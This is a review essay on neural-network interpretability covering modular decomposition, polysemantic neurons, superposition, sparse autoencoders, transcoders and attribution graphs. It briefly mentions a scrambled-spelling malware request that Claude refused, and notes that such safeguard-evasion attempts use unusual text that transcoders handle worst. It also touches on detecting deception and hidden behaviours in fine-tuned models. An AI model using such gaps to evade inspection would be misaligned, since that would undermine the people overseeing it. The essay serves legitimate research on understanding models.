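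The main result concerns networks of 256 neurons trained on 11 tasks. Some used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, as their activation function, and others used tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1. Earlier work had found specialized groups of neurons in softplus networks but not in tanh networks. Saha and colleagues compared two tasks with no obvious computation in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger.

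| Parts ablated | Score, softplus | Score, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, chosen by how much they vary in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Blocks found by an orthogonal map | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Blocks found by an invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Searching for a better permutation raised the tanh score only to 0.08. The tanh networks thus had separable parts that no choice of neurons revealed, though they were still less separable than the softplus networks. Scores rise from level to level partly because each search starts from a simpler solution and the researchers keep whichever version does best on a rough estimate of the dissociation. But that would hardly explain a jump from 0.08 to 0.37 on new trials.

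A rotation is not always enough to separate the functions. In the motion and colour networks, neurons and orthogonal maps both scored near zero at every block size, and only invertible maps worked. In the same networks, a single direction predicted 77% of the variance in the strength of the motion signal, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so information that can be read from activations may have little effect on performance. The separation was also incomplete, since ablating z_rest reduced accuracy to about 72% on both tasks.

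The experiments on vision and language models provide weaker evidence. The researchers trained M on pairs of examples, such as one photograph in two painting styles or two photographs in one style, then checked which images were close together in each block. In Swin-Base, an image transformer, an image's nearest neighbours in the style block shared its style 16 times as often as those in the content block when M was an invertible map. The ratio was 7 for an orthogonal map and 1.1 for a permutation. Grammar and meaning separated in a similar way in small language models, but content and style hardly separated in the ResNet family of image classifiers.

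Saha and colleagues describe these results in their abstract as dissociations under ablation, but their experiments measured retrieval of similar examples, not performance after removing a block. They propose testing whether removing the content block impairs object recognition but not judgements of texture. Until someone runs that test, the results show how the models arrange information but not which parts their behaviour depends on.

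### A definition for classifiers

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, give a pass-or-fail definition. They divide a classifier into one component per class, each of which keeps some of the original neurons, and predict the class whose component gives the highest score. The network is decomposable if the components meet three conditions:

1. On inputs near a decision boundary, where a small change could alter the predicted class, the combined components disagree with the original network at most 10% of the time.
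2. For any two components, the number of neurons in both is at most half the number in at least one.
3. Every component is at least 30% smaller than the original.

The emphasis on boundaries is sensible because two classifiers can easily agree on clear-cut examples. The researchers used the 20% of examples with the smallest gap between the top two classes. The second condition is also necessary, because one pruning method disagreed with the original on only 1% of these examples, but it did so by keeping nearly the same neurons for every class.

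Only one of the four combinations of network and task passed. BERT, a language transformer, passed when sorting text into 14 categories, with 5.2% disagreement and a largest overlap of 0.36. It failed when sorting news articles into four categories, with 21% disagreement, and two image classifiers also failed on fidelity. The abstract's statement that language transformers largely preserve their decisions is therefore based on one success in two attempts.

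Even that success is modest. Each component kept half of the neurons. Two random halves would share about a quarter of all neurons and together cover about three quarters, giving an overlap of 0.33. The most similar pair of BERT components barely exceeded this, but a limit of 0.5 would have allowed each to share two thirds of its neurons with the other. The definition also requires only that each component be sufficient for its class. It does not require that the network still handle the other classes when a component is removed, so a network can meet the definition without showing a double dissociation.

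The failures are also hard to interpret. When Lee and colleagues reran the search from different initial settings, BERT failed on the task it had passed, with an overlap of 0.92. A failed search therefore does not prove that no decomposition exists, especially when it considers only whole neurons or channels.

### How much freedom a search may have

An invertible map on 256 neurons has 65,536 adjustable numbers, so it might be flexible enough to find modules in any network. It nearly always can when the network's last layer computes the answers to tasks A and B as two weighted sums of its activations. Unless one sum is a multiple of the other, some invertible map turns each sum into a separate coordinate. Setting one coordinate to zero then destroys one answer and leaves the other exactly right, however much the earlier layers mix the two tasks.

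Limiting how much the map can stretch activations rules out some of these solutions. If two neurons compute s and s + 0.001t, recovering t requires multiplying their difference by 1,000, and a map that does this probably relies on an accident. Recurrent networks are also a harder test than a last layer, because the altered activations pass through a nonlinear function at every later step and the network must still perform the spared task.

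Saha and colleagues ran several controls on the motion and colour networks. The learned maps had an average score of 0.261. Random maps with the same amounts of stretching scored 0.0009, which is not very surprising because they had not been optimised. A more demanding control repeated the whole search after shuffling the correct answers, and gave a score of 0.010. In Swin-Base, shuffling the content and style labels also removed the separation. These results rule out the simplest worry, that a flexible map can produce modules for arbitrary labels.

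The most informative controls used pairs of real tasks that overlap. One paired a simple comparison of two stimuli with the same comparison after a delay. Another paired the simple comparison with a version in which a cue determined which stimuli to compare. Neither pair scored above 0.06 in either kind of network, even with the most favourable settings. The method can therefore give a negative result when the labels are meaningful.

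The score may still depend mostly on the tasks. The search separated the unrelated pair of tasks in both softplus and tanh networks, but it did not separate the overlapping pairs in either. Researchers could test this by holding the tasks fixed and varying the network, for example by training some networks to use separate hidden neurons for two tasks and others to use the same neurons for both. The existing comparison gives some reason for concern, because the difference between softplus and tanh networks on the unrelated tasks falls from 0.59 when the parts are neurons to 0.36 after a rotation and 0.23 after a general linear map. In this case at least, the score distinguished less between the two kinds of network when the search had more freedom.

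## Whether single neurons are the natural parts

Searches over combinations of neurons are hard to trust because they leave researchers so much freedom in choosing the parts. Treating single neurons as the parts removes that freedom, since the architecture defines the neurons before training begins. A layer also applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes neurons units in the calculation. If every neuron had one clear meaning, researchers could label them all and follow a network's computation by reading the labels.

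Interpretability researchers started with neurons and then mostly moved away from them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give three reasons. Neurons often activate on many unrelated inputs, the way a network represents a concept seems to change from layer to layer, and some abilities, such as recalling a fact, seem to depend on many neurons at once.

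A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is polysemantic. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. When it is active, a researcher cannot tell which of the two the network has detected, and ablating it may damage the network's ability to recognize both. Similarly, a neuron that responded to both deception and recipes would be unreliable for detecting deception. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that express a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

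### Five features in two dimensions

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) gives the counting argument behind it. A layer with n neurons has at most n perpendicular directions, so if it represents more than n independent concepts, some of their directions must overlap.

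In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover it. When the features were usually present, the networks kept only the most important ones. When they were sparse, meaning that each was absent from most inputs, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions.

Suppose a network has to store five features, A to E, in two numbers. It can give each feature an arrow of length 1 and space the arrows evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. To store an input, it adds up the arrows of the features that are present. To read a feature back, it measures how far the stored point lies along that feature's arrow. If w_j is the arrow for feature j, h the stored point and b a constant called the bias, the reading is

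y_j = ReLU(w_j · h + b)

The overlap between two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them, which is about 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for arrows 144 degrees apart. If only A is present, the readings before the bias and the ReLU are 1 for A, 0.31 for its neighbours B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. A bias of −0.31 lowers the neighbours' readings to zero, and the ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. Only A is left, with a reading of 0.69 that later weights can scale back up to 1.

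| Features present | Readings for A, B, C, D, E before the bias | Final readings |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62, −0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| A and C | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme can fail badly when two features are present. If A and C are both present, the network detects neither and instead detects B, which is absent. Features rarely occur together when inputs are sparse. If each of the five features is present in half of all inputs, independently of the others, two or more are present 81% of the time. If each is present in 1% of inputs, two or more are present about 0.1% of the time. A network that stored just two features at right angles would miss at least one of the other three on about 3% of inputs, so superposition is the better choice when features are this sparse.

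A layer with 4,096 dimensions can hold far more than 4,096 nearly perpendicular directions, because two random directions in a space that large typically overlap by only about 0.016. These small overlaps still add up when many features are present at once.

If the two numbers in the example are the activations of two neurons, at least one neuron must be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several features, because five arrows cannot all lie along two axes. But a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two. The mixed neurons in the earlier example with a + b and c − d are polysemantic, but a rotation separates the two quantities completely, whereas no rotation can separate five features in two dimensions.

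Superposition might also occur in some parts of a network and not others. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in a transformer's residual stream, but not in the neurons of the feed-forward layers. The residual stream is the running list of numbers to which every layer adds its result. Linsefors argues that compression is needed much more there, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If this is right, a network's neurons could be readable even though the information passed between them is compressed.

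### The car and the dogs

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire argues that most neurons are understandable as they are, without a second network to untangle them. Cammarata helped find the circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition, and now thinks they misread it. Cammarata describes the essay as informal and its thesis as a working hypothesis.

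The circuit is in InceptionV1, where in 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread out into a set of dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. In the example with five features, storing A among overlapping arrows is useful only because a later step reads A back. Cammarata now reports that nothing in InceptionV1 reads the supposed car combination, and attributes the connections to ordinary generalization and composition. It was the only circuit of this kind that the two researchers published, and Cammarata knows of no other.

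The case for superposition in image models is weaker without its best-known example, but the hypothesis could still be true because it never depended on one circuit. Cammarata has also reinterpreted the neuron for cats and cars as responding to a V shape that both share, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

The retrained versions of InceptionV1 are stronger evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with the same size and training data, but with later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had made the original layer hard to interpret, changing the architecture without adding neurons should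 not have fixed the problem.

Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories rather than combining unrelated things. For example, a single neuron for many kinds of car became several more specific neurons in the larger versions. This is consistent with networks responding to a lack of space by making coarser distinctions. However, an image classifier may be an unusually easy case. InceptionV1 sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and has 1,024 channels in its last layer, so it has little need to store several times more features than neurons. A language model, by contrast, has to deal with almost everything people write about.

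### How a neuron acquires a second meaning

Cammarata proposes recursive generalization as an alternative to superposition, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and develops related meanings from it during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, but its training history shows how the meanings are related.

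If superposition is the explanation, the features that share a neuron need not be related, because a network can combine features in many almost equally good ways. If recursive generalization is the explanation, each meaning a neuron takes on should be close to an earlier one, and researchers should be able to trace the steps in copies of the network saved during training. Cammarata did this with InceptionV1's original architecture, which still produces messy deep layers when retrained, and found that even the least legible neurons had taken on new meanings close to their earlier ones.

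However, people can easily find a connection between two things once they know that the two share a neuron. A convincing test would mix pairs of meanings from the same neuron with pairs from different neurons, and ask people to rate how closely related each pair is without telling them which pairs are which. If recursive generalization is common, they should rate the pairs from the same neuron as much more closely related.

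### Nine poles in ten

Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Each neuron in this kind of model computes two weighted sums, passes one through a smooth variant of ReLU, and multiplies the results. Its activation can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata judges the two signs, or poles, separately. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and about 2–4% were not yet understood. The share of neurons with one main job at each pole could be lower than 90%, since both poles would have to qualify.

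The essay contrasts this with two estimates from 2023. Researchers at Anthropic scored the neurons of a small one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

The three figures come from different models and tools and measure different things, so they do not form a trend. Cammarata attributes the improvement to better tools and more modern models, but the figures are not enough to determine how much of it is due to either, or to a more lenient standard.

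Cammarata acknowledges in a footnote that the share of neurons with one job depends heavily on how many weak activations a researcher counts and on what the researcher considers to be one thing. One neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people around him. Another responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Each has one job if only strong activations count, and several related jobs otherwise. In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when judged by their strong activations.

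### Whether weak activations matter

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a later companion paper, tests weak activations directly in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model is a mixture of experts, meaning that its layers contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router activates a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero on every pass through the network raised the loss by only 2.9%. Neurons thus have most of their influence when they are strongly active, which supports Cammarata's focus on strong activations.

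*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply by inneratom-ai (2026), points out that this test left one expert untouched because the model uses it for every token. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, rather than 7.8%. inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose, by a factor of between 1.4 and 6.1, in the three other families of models without experts.

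inneratom-ai also found that the neurons in two mixture-of-experts models looked unusually selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. Sorting the same tokens with k-means made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet repeated this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. It has also announced a separate test of the 90% figure.

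### What counts as one thing

A label for a neuron usually describes the text that activates it, but this can hide what its activations have in common. Many of the Titanic neuron's seemingly unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which an automated tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text. A comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a hypothetical neuron that is more active when a system is warmer, and also when two different gases mix. It looks polysemantic to anyone who has not heard of entropy, which increases in both cases.

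Tigges and colleagues therefore group a neuron's activations by computational function, meaning which earlier parts of the network cause them and how later parts use them, and call each group a mode. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. This is similar to Cammarata's result but doesn't confirm the 90% figure, because the model and definition are different. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. For example, one neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. It isn't clear why the network put the two together, though the words have the same ending and Colorado does have tornadoes.

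Checking whether a neuron's description predicts its behavior is a better test than judging whether the description sounds plausible. The researchers had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them, then gave the descriptions to a second model. The second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which makes the test easy for a neuron with a specific topic. In a harder test, the second model used the description to guess the neuron's activation on each token. When the researchers disabled the neuron and substituted these guesses, the guesses undid 73% of the damage that any replacement could have undone. This test covered only the neuron's strong activations.

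Shone and Dunlap instead looked at what neurons contribute to the output. A neuron in a feed-forward layer always adds the same list of numbers to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automatically written label, based on the text that activates it, does not mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is strong evidence that what many neurons add is more consistent than what activates them. Such neurons can still be hard to label by both cause and effect, since a password cracker and a Gospel have little in common except the name.

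### From readable neurons to explained behaviour

Several researchers doubt that readable neurons would tell us much about how a large model works. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports three replies to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts, a Stanford researcher, considered the essay little more than a hunch and thought it left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture.

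Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be right, just as a dictionary could define 90% of the words in a book without explaining its plot. By inneratom-ai's measure, the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons to predict one token nearly as well as usual. Even if all of them were accurately labeled, someone would still have to work out how they interact. Cammarata leaves open how much combinations of neurons matter.

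Some behaviours depend on a manageable number of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. On questions that require finding the state a city is in and then that state's capital, small groups of neurons represented the intermediate steps, such as the move from city to state. Changing these neurons' activations changed the answer. But these tasks are short and the researchers knew their steps in advance, so explaining them is very different from explaining why an agent deceived someone during a day of work.

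Facts seem to be less concentrated. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented related concepts. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained to do so. All of this work uses open models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the findings apply to those companies' private architectures, but expects at least some of them to.

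Single neurons also do better than expected against the learned features that replaced them as units of analysis. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders, second networks that approximate a layer's computation using only a few features at a time. Many of their features were essentially single neurons, and the most active neurons were about as interpretable as the transcoders' features. The remaining features represented many interpretable concepts that no single neuron captured, but they varied between transcoders trained from different random starting points. It is therefore unclear how many belong to the original network.

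## Sparse dictionaries of features and the circuits built from them

Even if most neurons can be interpreted individually, a network may represent some concepts only through combinations of neurons. Researchers train sparse autoencoders to find such combinations. Each feature in an autoencoder's dictionary is a direction that can involve every neuron in the layer.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

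In the example with five features stored in two numbers, we chose the arrows ourselves, so we knew how to read the features back. Researchers who study a real layer see only the stored points. The autoencoder has to learn the arrows from many millions of those points, without labels for the features.

Its encoder turns the layer's activations x into a longer list z, with one number for each feature in the dictionary. Its decoder then uses z to rebuild the activations:

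z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and z_j is the activation of feature j. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimize the average of

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_m|)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real and rebuilt activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most features to zero on any input. Without it, a dictionary with more features than the layer has dimensions could rebuild the activations perfectly in countless ways, most of them meaningless. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. Developers keep every direction at length 1, because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by making directions longer and feature activations smaller.

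Suppose the autoencoder has learned the five arrows, and only feature A is present, so x = (1, 0). With the readings from the earlier example, z is (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0) and the rebuilt point is (0.69, 0). If λ is 0.1, the error is 0.095, the penalty is 0.069, and the loss is about 0.16. Scaling up the encoder until A's activation is 1 removes the error and lowers the loss to 0.1. An activation of 0.95 lowers it slightly more, to 0.098, so this penalty makes features look weaker than they are. Newer designs avoid the problem by limiting how many features are active instead of how large their activations are. TopK autoencoders, for example, keep only the k largest activations for each input.

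The features in the finished dictionary have no labels. To interpret a feature, a person or a language model reads the passages that activate it most and writes a description. In automated scoring, a model then uses the description to predict where else the feature is active.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An autoencoder describes a layer's activations at one point, but not how the network computed them. A transcoder instead predicts a feed-forward layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer and let researchers calculate how strongly a feature in one layer drives a feature in a later one.

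Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the output of their own layer and every later one. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, E_ℓ is the encoder there and D_k→ℓ is the decoder from layer k to layer ℓ, then the features a_ℓ and the predicted output ŷ_ℓ are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ a_1 + D_2→ℓ a_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

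JumpReLU sets an activation to zero if it is below a learned threshold. Training minimizes the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

Cross-layer transcoders shorten explanations. When the researchers asked a model to complete an analogy between Zagreb and Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer produced a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in the first layer. The shorter path could be wrong, though. The separate transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, and if the original network does this too, the cross-layer transcoder hides it.

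Replacing every feed-forward layer of an 18-layer model with the transcoder left the most likely next token unchanged on 50% of test prompts. The researchers used prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so very easy prompts did not inflate the figure. To study a single prompt, they hold the attention patterns fixed and add error nodes, which are the differences between each layer's real output and the transcoder's prediction. The result matches the original model exactly, but only because the error nodes supply whatever the features miss.

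Once these quantities are fixed, the total input to a feature is a simple sum. An earlier feature with activation a_s and connection weight w contributes a_s × w to it. An attribution graph displays these contributions as arrows between the words of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Removing the less influential nodes typically leaves a tenth of the original nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. The remaining graph often has hundreds of nodes, so researchers group related features by hand.

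### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model at the time, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital, or memorized the association between the two cities.

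The attribution graph contained both a shortcut and a two-step route. In the two-step route, the word "Dallas" activated Dallas features, which activated Texas features. Separately, the word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital city. The Texas and capital-naming features together activated features that promote the word "Austin".

The graph describes the transcoder, so the researchers tested this account on Claude itself. After fixing the feature labels and groups, they inhibited one group at a time by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their usual values. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the capital-naming features largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the features for "capital" weakened the capital-naming features but left the Texas features largely unaffected, so each of these two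 steps in the calculation could be disrupted largely without affecting the other.

The researchers also ran the prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. When they went back to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

The swap is the best evidence for the two-step route because it produced a specific new answer that the route predicts. The effects on other features are weaker evidence because the procedure guarantees some of them. It holds activations before a chosen layer at their altered values, so features before that layer respond as the graph predicts whether or not the model works that way. The inhibition experiments use negative activations, which never occur in normal use, so they show what the features can influence more clearly than how much they usually contribute.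 Arora and colleagues later found the same kind of step from city to state in the neurons of an open model, which makes it less likely that the transcoder created the step.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Outside researchers can now make attribution graphs of open models with software announced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, hosts replications and extensions by researchers at five organisations.

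### What the graphs leave out

The most serious omission is how attention patterns form. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph shows an arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the output. It does not show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. Older methods could explain this, so Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method is in some ways a step backwards. When they gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model had copied the letter B, but not how it had recognised 1945 as the right answer.

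Where an attention head attends depends on its scores for pairs of positions, and researchers can write each score as a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah describes the important pairs for an induction head, which continues a repeated phrase such as "Aunt Sally". Each pair consists of a feature for some word at the current position and a feature for "the previous word was that word" at the other position. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added this kind of information to attribution graphs. This fills the largest gap in the graphs but makes them harder to read, because with about 100 active features at each position, every pair of positions has about 10,000 pairs of features.

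Error nodes can also hide a mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and Claude refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what triggered the refusal. Attempts to get around a model's safeguards often use unusual text, which the transcoder handles worst.

A graph also omits inactive features by default, even though their inactivity may explain the model's output. For example, Claude has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. To explain why Claude makes up facts about someone, researchers need to know why those features stayed off. Researchers found these features by comparing prompts about real and invented people, but they already needed an idea of what to look for.

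### Reconstruction error

How much a dictionary misses depends partly on its size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders of eight sizes on one layer of GPT-2 small. They measured the squared error and the "loss recovered", which is 100% if the rebuilt activations work as well as the originals and 0% if they work no better than setting the whole layer's activations to zero.

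| Features in the dictionary | Active per token | Squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 6,144 | 44 | 1.63 | 96.5% |
| 49,152 | 42 | 1.21 | 97.8% |
| 98,304 | 44 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

A dictionary 128 times as large removed only 58% of the error, and the last doubling removed only 6% of what was left. The percentages of loss recovered also make the dictionaries look better than they are, because the baseline is zeroing a whole layer, which does great damage. If a model's loss were normally 3 and rose to 10 with the layer zeroed, recovering 98% would still leave a loss of 3.14. Developers would consider an increase of 0.14 a significant setback in a new model.

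For cross-layer transcoders, the normalized error was about 11.5% in the 18-layer model, using 10 million features, and 21.7% in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million. Errors also grow as they pass through the network. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in the version with error nodes, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the match became much worse over further layers. The graphs did better at ranking the effect of one feature on another, with a correlation of 0.72 between predicted and measured effects. The graphs are therefore more reliable for generating hypotheses than for replacing the model.

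### Features that split and combine

Changing the size of a dictionary changes what its features mean, so even a large dictionary may not contain the network's true features. Leask and colleagues cite an early example of feature splitting, in which one feature in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. The small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, and the larger one had three, for letters, digits and encoded text.

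Ameisen and colleagues tested for feature splitting with twelve prompts that Claude completed with the word "during". A general feature for saying "during" should have been active on all twelve, but no feature was, and features became less general as the transcoder grew. A related problem is feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates instead of a general one on some inputs. For example, a feature for US cities might respond to every city except New York and Los Angeles, so anyone who used it to detect mentions of US cities would miss the two largest.

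The sparsity penalty can also lead the autoencoder to combine features that the network keeps separate. Suppose a network represents "blue" and "square" as perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. An autoencoder with a feature for each can rebuild a blue square exactly, with a penalty of λ × 2. An autoencoder with a single "blue square" feature along the diagonal can also do so, with an activation of 1.41 and a penalty of λ × 1.41. With three colours and three shapes, a large dictionary may therefore learn nine combinations instead of six basic features.

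Leask and colleagues used two tests to determine whether dictionaries contain a canonical set of features, by which they mean a unique and complete set whose features cannot be divided further. In the first test, they moved features from a dictionary of 1,536 into one of 768. The 657 features without a close counterpart in the smaller dictionary, including one for the phrase "make sure", usually reduced the error, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

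The second test was to train an autoencoder on the feature directions of another autoencoder. The new autoencoder expressed each of 49,152 features as a combination of about four pieces from a dictionary of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein became a combination that included science, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of the pieces, a language model picked the right original feature out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The combinations show that many features share meaningful pieces. But they accounted for only 55% of the variance in the original directions, so they don't show that a feature like the one for Einstein is made up entirely of such pieces.

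Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical features exist, and recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. Other researchers divide a network's weights instead of its activations. A third option is to change what the autoencoder describes. In a June 2026 post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson average the activations over a whole conversation turn before training the autoencoder. When a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, the most active ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. They were worse for picking out the right turn from ten (74% accuracy, against 95% for ordinary features) because they discard specific words.

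### Different dictionaries from the same data

Even two dictionaries of the same size can contain different features. An autoencoder starts with random weights, and Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how much those starting weights affect the features it learns. They trained two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each on the same layer of a small language model, using the same text in the same order. They then paired the features one-to-one to maximize average similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder weights. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

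Only 42% of the features were shared. In a larger test with Llama 3 8B and about 131,000 features, 30% were shared. The unshared features were not all noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a good automated score, but its closest match in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. Across nine runs on the small model, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the others.

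The amount of disagreement depends on the method. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. Autoencoders with the penalty on activation size agreed more than TopK autoencoders. Earlier studies that used this penalty and smaller dictionaries found that more than 90% of features were shared. A single run therefore does not give a complete list of what a network represents, though this does not mean every feature is arbitrary.

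Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence of sparse dictionaries in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They found that stable features, which reappear in other runs, carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text. Unstable features had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface details. Many unstable features also seem to be different descriptions of the same thing. If a network uses a plane to represent something, one run may describe that plane with two perpendicular directions and another with the same pair rotated by 45 degrees. No feature in one dictionary then closely matches one in the other, although both describe the same plane.

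This reply makes the instability less worrying for ordinary text, but it is less reassuring about rare behaviour, because a feature that matters only when a model deceives someone could have almost no effect on average. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) tries to make features more consistent by penalizing the autoencoder's weights. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares features by their direction and by how ablating them changes the output. In the image model DINOv2, the share of matched pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

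### Readable features in random networks

Readable features were supposed to be the main evidence that a dictionary had found something real. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether highlighted words had activated that feature.

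For the larger models, the scores were similar whether the weights were trained or random, but in the smallest models, random networks scored noticeably lower. As a control, the researchers replaced each word's usual input numbers with new random ones every time the word appeared, and the scores fell to about the level of chance. The scores for random networks therefore reflect more than chance, but high scores don't necessarily reflect anything a network has learned.

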